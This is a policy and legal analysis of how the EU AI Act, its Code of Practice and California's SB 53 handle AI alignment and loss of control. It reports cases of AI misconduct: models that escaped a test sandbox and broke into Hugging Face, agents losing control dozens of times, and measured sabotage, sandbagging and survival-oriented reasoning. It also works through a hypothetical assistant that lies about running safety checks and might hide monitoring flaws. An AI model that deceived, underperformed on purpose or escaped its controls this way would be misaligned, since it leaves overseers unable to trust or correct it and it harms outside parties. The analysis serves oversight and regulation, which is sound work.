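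The argument from expertise is convincing for some questions, such as how to test whether a stop button works, but weaker for others. Suppose an employer's software rejects 10,000 job applicants a year, 200 of them wrongly. If the employer reviews a random 5 percent of the rejections afterwards, it will see about 10 of the mistakes. If it reviews the 1,000 rejections that the software flags as doubtful, and half the mistakes are among them, it will see 100. If it spends two minutes on every rejection, it will see all 200, but the review will take about 333 hours. An engineer can estimate these numbers, but deciding that seeing 10 mistakes is enough is a judgment about the applicants' rights.

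Critics can influence that judgment only if they see it in time. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and consumer groups and trade unions have seats in the committee. But the committee's minutes and working papers are confidential. The Commission argues that *Public.Resource.Org* doesn't apply until a reference appears in the Official Journal, since a draft has no legal effect. That is a fair reading of the ruling, but it means the right of access begins after the committee has settled the content. Parliament and the member states can still object to a published standard.

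In April 2026 the European Ombudsman sought a meeting to explore whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the Commission doesn't have to comply.

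### Postponed until the standards are ready

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for harmonised standards and an extended deadline in August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, when providers would have had to meet them without any harmonised standards.

The EU instead changed the dates. Its amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason for the change. The law firm Cooley calls the delay in the standards the primary reason for the Annex III postponement. Danish Standards, which runs the AI committee's secretariat according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), says in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that companies should have the standards before the rules apply. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White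 & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The date from which people can use Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so a lawyer might argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and deployers would have trouble explaining systems that providers don't yet have to make interpretable.

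The Commission first proposed that the countdown to the requirements begin once the standards or a substitute were available, and that the requirements apply to Annex III systems by December 2027 at the latest. The final law sets fixed dates, so the requirements will apply even if the committee is late again. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four. Six years from the original request would be May 2029, although the oversight draft seems likely to be finished sooner.

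The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning any but could issue guidance to fill the gap. Guidance is safer for providers to rely on than their own guesses, but following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

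## Alignment and loss of control in the EU rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the main safety duties for developers of the most capable models, doesn't mention alignment. The word appears in Recital 110, in the phrase "alignment with human intent", and in the annex on providers' documentation, but neither passage specifies how well aligned a model has to be.

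Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
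- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A model that resists being shut down could fit that definition, but only the recital shows that legislators had such a model in mind. A code of practice addressed this gap for Article 55 within a year of the Act's entry into force, whereas the Court of Justice took almost nine years to fill a similar gap in the GDPR.

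### From "alignment" to "loss of control"

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has three chapters, of which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the relevant one here. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting for nine months and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

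On alignment, the recital mentions only human intent. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" and, separately, "misalignment with human values", and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the latter. Both are among ten "propensities", or tendencies, that can be sources of systemic risk. Others include "lawlessness", colluding with other AI systems, discriminatory bias and making things up.

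The Code's glossary defines deception but not misalignment. The Code partly settles whose intent counts, because a provider must document for the regulator how it intends the model to behave. The provider must state the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. An inspector can compare the model's behaviour with that document. By this measure, a model is misaligned with human intent if it departs from what its developer wanted. A model that follows a bad specification would pass unless someone could show that it was misaligned with human values, and the Code provides no comparable document for judging that.

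### From a risk to a decision

Each signatory writes a safety framework, which is its plan for managing these risks, and sends it unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before it releases a model, it goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each could materialise.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
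3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sorts models into risk tiers that it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. Its estimate of the risk can be much less precise, such as a range of probabilities or the single word "moderate".

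The Code mixes firm requirements with examples and options, and the difference is easy to miss in a document of this length:

| Subject | What a signatory must do | What it may choose or need only consider |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Assess it for every model the Code covers | Which sources of the risk, such as misalignment, deserve most attention |
| Tests | Use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing, and minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers | Whether to test capabilities, tendencies or both |
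| Outside evaluators | Use qualified ones, with exceptions | Which evaluators to appoint |
| Risk tiers | Base them on capabilities | Whether to include tendencies such as deception |
| Safeguards | Make them appropriate, and robust against attempts to get round them | Which to use, such as filtering training data or monitoring the model's output |
| Report to the AI Office | Describe the model's tendencies, its intended behaviour and all relevant test results | How to express the estimate of risk |

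The second row depends on how "and/or" is read. Signatories must test a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. (Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools.) A provider could argue that it need not test whether the model would try to escape human control, because its tests showed that the model can't. This argument is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less convincing as models improve. The duty to describe the model uses "and" instead, so the provider must report on the model's propensities in any case, though it might have little to report if it never tested them.

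The exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators are also broader than they appear. A provider can do without them if it genuinely searches and finds nobody qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the Code can serve as the reference if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on tests of capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no "known" difference in its tendencies that would materially increase the risk. Because only known differences count, a provider could meet this last condition without checking for a new tendency to deceive.

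### Interpretability and visible reasoning

The Code does not require a provider to understand how its model works internally. It lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk and, where "appropriate", gives evaluators access to internal data such as the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

It is more specific about the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. After release, a provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's chains of thought, if it has any, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Most of the other passages on the subject are examples of what a provider might do, such as filtering out training data that could make the model's written reasoning unfaithful, or telling the AI Office that a new model's reasoning is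 harder for humans to read, which makes it harder to judge whether safeguards work.

That last example could be important because it gives the regulator a chance to learn that a method of oversight is failing. But the Code doesn't forbid providers from releasing a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Unlike CK under the GDPR, the AI Office has no right to a faithful account of why a frontier model did something.

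The Code's most concrete protection against loss of control is in its security requirements. They count AI models among the possible "insider threats" to the company that built them, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. A signatory must reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. It must do this with sandboxes (closed environments for running software), which an inspector can ask to see, or with something equally effective.

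### A model that deceives its users

Suppose a provider is about to release a coding assistant. In 1,000 test tasks, the assistant told the user 30 times that it had run a safety check it had skipped.

The provider first has to decide whether the 30 cases count as deception, which the Code defines as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. If the cases look random, the provider could call them errors and record them as unreliability, which is also on the list of tendencies. If 25 of them occurred when the check would have failed, calling them errors is much harder to defend.

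If this behaviour could plausibly contribute to a loss of control, the provider must then write at least one scenario in which it does. For example, the assistant might review code for the company's next model and conceal a flaw in the monitoring software. The provider's tests for this must make it difficult for the model to notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most such work.

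Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, which depends more on its own framework than on anything in the Code. For example, two hypothetical companies have the same assistant. Company A's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can work unsupervised for a day and deceives users in more than 1 percent of tests. The assistant meets both conditions, so Company A must add safeguards before release. Company B's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can disable its own monitoring in more than half of attempts. The assistant succeeds in a fifth of attempts, which is below the threshold. Company B must still take the 30 cases into account and explain why the overall risk is acceptable, but it can release the assistant as it is.

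Company A might retrain the assistant on the 30 cases and find that it now deceives users in only 2 out of 1,000 tasks. The Code requires the company to describe the limits of this safeguard. One limit the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. Company A therefore has to consider whether retraining removed the deception or made it harder to detect.

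Both companies send the AI Office a model report by the time of release, or an interim version if the Office allows a short delay. The report includes the test results and methods, why the company considers the risk acceptable, and what would change that judgment. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If deception occurred in 3 percent of a test's outputs, five samples would include a case only about 14 percent of the time, and the Office would need nearly 100 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples. The company must also add any transcript that materially helps to explain a risk, but it initially decides which ones do.

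The discovery doesn't count as a serious incident, because the deception happened in a test and harmed nobody. If the released assistant later contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have five days from learning of its involvement to send a first report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger the duty to report.

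If the company discovers the deception only after release, it has to update the model report when the finding materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable. The Code requires this update within "a reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The experts who chaired the drafting call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are hardly neutral, but there is a good case that the Code makes Article 55 enforceable. Under the article alone, the AI Office would have to prove that a company had failed to "mitigate" a risk that the article doesn't name. The Code lets the Office check whether the company wrote a scenario, ran the tests, hired outsiders and stopped where its own framework required, all without having to define alignment. The Code also avoids some of the vagueness that made the order against LabMD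 unenforceable. If Company A releases the assistant with a deception rate of 3 percent, it has broken its own written commitment.

The Code requires providers to justify their risk tiers but doesn't say what level of risk is too high, and its definition of "appropriate" refers back to the purpose of assessing and reducing risk. A company with strict tiers can more easily break its commitments than one with lax tiers, which gives companies some reason to promise less. China's standard has many faults, but it doesn't let developers choose their own pass mark.

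A provider can also change its tiers, but it has to record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five working days. Since there must always be a tier that the model hasn't reached, a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to add another above it. This is sensible if the top tier only triggers more safeguards, but it means the list of tiers doesn't by itself contain a final limit.

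Companies' freedom to choose their own risk tiers has some limits. The framework has to be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and best practice means whatever providers of these models accept as best. A company that fell well behind its competitors would therefore have trouble defending its framework. The AI Office could also reject a justification as inadequate, but it would then have to say what level of risk it considers acceptable, which the Code's drafters avoided doing. If all the leading companies chose similar and rather permissive tiers, comparing them would not help, and their own practice would define the duty, as it did for the American employers that Edelman studied.

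### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", whereas meeting a harmonised standard would create a presumption of compliance. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

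Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as the others and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, but it may find it hard to depart far from the Code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU, so this is a practitioner's impression and not an official position. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* is consistent with it. In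 describing the law, it lists loss of control, a category from the voluntary Code, among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and makes no distinction between those that signed and those that didn't.

### A checklist for one commitment

The Code has also needed interpreting. Commitment 8 requires signatories to make people responsible for managing systemic risk, give them enough resources and promote "a healthy risk culture". Its first part divides the work into four roles: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, monitoring how others manage them, and checking that the whole arrangement works.

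The Code already describes a division of responsibilities that is presumed to be adequate. A committee of the board oversees the risks, and the executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing them. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors this work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks it.

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's department for digital policy published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report interprets the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk by its wording, context and purpose, much as the Court of Justice interprets legislation. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for the four roles, which it says most need clarification.

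A provider that wants to know what Article 55 requires of its management can now consult the article, the commitment, the model organisation chart and the checklist. The Code must be read in line with guidance from the AI Office, but it isn't clear whether this report counts as such guidance. If it doesn't, departing from the checklist wouldn't necessarily mean departing from the Code.

The checklist should help a company set up a risk department, and an inspector can verify most of its items in an afternoon. But because these items are easy to verify, an AI Office that can't easily tell whether a model is aligned may settle for checking whether the company has a risk committee.

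### The first months of enforcement

Providers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for the first year. The main powers it gained on 2 August 2026 are to demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a provider to take corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

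The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply with the duties on systemic risk, but warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models. Even with 15 providers, a staff of 36 would have fewer than three people per provider to read the companies' reports.

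The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were "simple" requests, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The full questions aren't public, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, described some of them to the press. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know:

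- how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent the safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with others. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

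None of the questions Virkkunen described is about whether a model is aligned. The first comes closest, since an AI that steals a model may well be the model itself, a risk that the Code's sandbox requirement addresses. The others concern things that a company can document. These questions are a reasonable place for a small team to start, and they suggest that the regulator will deal with alignment mostly through security, access and monitoring.

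The Office has also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer of 2026, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. As far as press reports show, the Commission had not fined anyone or recalled a model by early December.

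Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. It may not, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a company could argue that its duties had not yet begun. That argument fails if the company was already selling the model in Europe. The exclusion also doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", though legislators presumably weren't thinking of a test that reached the real world by accident. The Code explicitly covers development before release, so a signatory whose unreleased model escaped because of a poor sandbox might have broken its voluntary commitments without breaking the law.

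## Company safety frameworks as binding law in California and other states

California law requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, as companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to do. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires these developers to write and publish the frameworks, and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they follow them. The think tank Brookings describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

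### What the legislators fixed and what they left open

The legislators decided which companies and which disasters the law covers. The main definitions, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, are:

- *Frontier model*: a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- *Large frontier developer*: a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates.
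- *Catastrophic risk*: a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

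The thresholds for computing power and revenue are rules in Kaplow's sense. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. Because such numbers go out of date, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting by January 2027.

The law never mentions a model's alignment. The phrase about evading control comes closest, but it applies only if the model could foreseeably contribute to a disaster on the scale described. A model that quietly ignores its developer's instructions while writing software isn't a catastrophic risk under this definition.

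California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. Another is the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer decides what to commit to, because the law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A developer that rarely consults outside assessors could probably comply by saying so, but one that writes that it will hire an assessor before every release must then hire one each time.

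A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can therefore drop an inconvenient commitment, but only openly and before breaking it.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

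California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the state's Attorney General to seek a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3 percent. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports, disclose serious incidents and avoid misleading statements.

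The law does not penalize a company for a false statement about its safety measures if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework.

### The clause on misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework.

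In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A more specific clause calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to deal with a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

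Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, more cautiously stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High. But the model had passed the thresholds in all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High and treated it as High to be safe.

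The report lists four cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, took action against suspicious accounts and limited some uses to people who had verified their identity. All four are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw no sign of the safeguards against misalignment and concluded that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

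*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the Midas Project had misread the clause. OpenAI said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report.

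The Midas Project read the clause as requiring OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment if a model has High cyber capability. OpenAI read it as requiring those safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

| High cyber capability (C) | Long-range autonomy (A) | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
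| Yes | No | **Safeguards required** | **Not required** |
| No | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| No | No | Not required | Not required |

The two readings differ only for a model with High cyber capability and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the website AI Lab Watch, summarised the new framework long before anyone had a reason to argue about the clause. It listed High cyber capability as a trigger for misalignment safeguards. The summary doesn't mention autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading, but it adds the word "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, but Encode isn't neutral, since the California Legislature lists it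 among the sources of the bill.

The post also limits the duty to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside OpenAI. If the post is right, releasing the model to customers wouldn't trigger the clause by itself. To tell whether the clause applied, someone would have to find out how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, which outsiders can't see.

### Proving that a model lacks an ability

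Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, it had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests, which measure something related. The model "did not demonstrate" the ability in those tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed with the result.

The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The safety report says that the newer model's results in simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", but improvement doesn't prove that the model had enough autonomy to matter. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the newer model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none.

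OpenAI used different standards of proof for cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because the tests had not demonstrated any. Suppose OpenAI initially thinks the model is as likely as not to have long-range autonomy, and its proxy tests detect the ability in 80 percent of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the model still has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent, chance of having the ability. A company can then skip the safeguards if the standard is whether the tests demonstrated autonomy, but it has to add them, even under OpenAI's reading, if the standard is whether it can rule autonomy out, as it was for cyber capability.

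OpenAI could answer that its caution about hacking was voluntary. If a precautionary rating automatically brings further legal duties, companies will hesitate to give one. A company can avoid this problem by stating in its framework how much evidence each threshold requires.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage another model when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model rarely deceived anyone covertly, but it sometimes underperformed on purpose, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival". Apollo warned that its results might reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI had relied on such an argument about autonomy.

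If the dispute reached a court, the judge would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote. SB 53 tells courts to construe the act itself liberally but gives no method for interpreting the frameworks. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, which would help the Midas Project. A judge who cared more about what OpenAI had meant would look at the explanation in its safety report. But if courts always accepted such explanations, a company could get out of a commitment by clarifying it on the day it would otherwise have broken it.

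If the court found OpenAI's reading reasonable but wrong, the company's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" would not be a violation, provided it was sincere. Its failure to add the safeguards would still be a violation, because no good-faith exception covers that failure.

The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

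### An escape the law didn't clearly cover

The misalignment clause came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the answers to their test might be stored there. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

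SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. It defines four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
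- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the attack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the item on deception could apply. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A lawyer could therefore argue from the text that OpenAI had to report the incident if the models had used deception to get out. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive, and the state would also have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had increased.

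In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such requirements could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI said it already monitored all agentic uses of its next model, Astra, for misalignment, including during training and testing. If California agreed, OpenAI's practice would become a legal duty for every large developer. American employers' grievance procedures became a duty in a similar but less formal way.

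### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

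Bonta plays down the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He therefore doesn't have to prove that the models were misaligned, which would be hard, and can focus on more familiar questions about the company, such as what it knew, how it secured its tests and what it told the public.

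The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The second is an old doctrine for conduct that endangers the community, such as polluting a river. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

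OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from what the Associated Press, paraphrasing him, called "the company's instructions or goals". By that measure, a model is aligned if it does what OpenAI wants, whereas the public nuisance claim is about what the models may do to everyone else.

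### Why the state might prefer older law

The complaint's opening paragraphs allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely fits SB 53, but neither they nor the caption cite that law. The state can still use SB 53 in its claim under the older unfair competition law, because an "unlawful" practice under that law includes a breach of another statute. SB 53 allows this because it adds to companies' duties under other laws without replacing them. Bonta's office had already warned companies in 2025 that existing California laws apply to AI (California Attorney General).

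The older laws have several advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while a court can use the older laws to order changes and take away profits. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and the attack on Hugging Face was far from one. Above all, a state that relies on SB 53's central duty must show that the company broke its own framework, so a vague or modest framework is a good defence. Under nuisance law, the state can argue that the company endangered the public even if it kept every promise it made.

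The legal terms "nuisance" and "unfair" give a developer very little guidance on how secure a test environment must be. If the state wins, it may have to be more specific, because an order to adopt "necessary" safeguards could be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was. OpenAI's published framework could help, since a judge could order the company to carry out specific measures it had already promised.

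Older law also lets more people sue. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but in the same month four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The groups argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know their systems don't consistently act as intended. They also call the systems "black boxes" and argue that companies can't protect the public from their models if they don't understand how the models work. If a court accepted that argument, a lack of interpretability could become part of an unfair practice even without a statute that mentions it. The court would then have to decide how well a company must understand its models.

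Other states have taken similar routes. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair practices law and common law (Florida Attorney General). Earlier, California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for letting it restructure as a for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, says the most important concession requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

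### Trust without much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to regulate a technology that changes quickly. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but they leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better laws. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned.

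The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final law does not.

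The events of 2026 mostly support the objection that SB 53 gives the government little power to verify compliance. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, and the public learned of OpenAI's role when OpenAI announced it. The Attorney General had to use subpoenas to ask how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and he complains that he received mostly public information and redacted documents.

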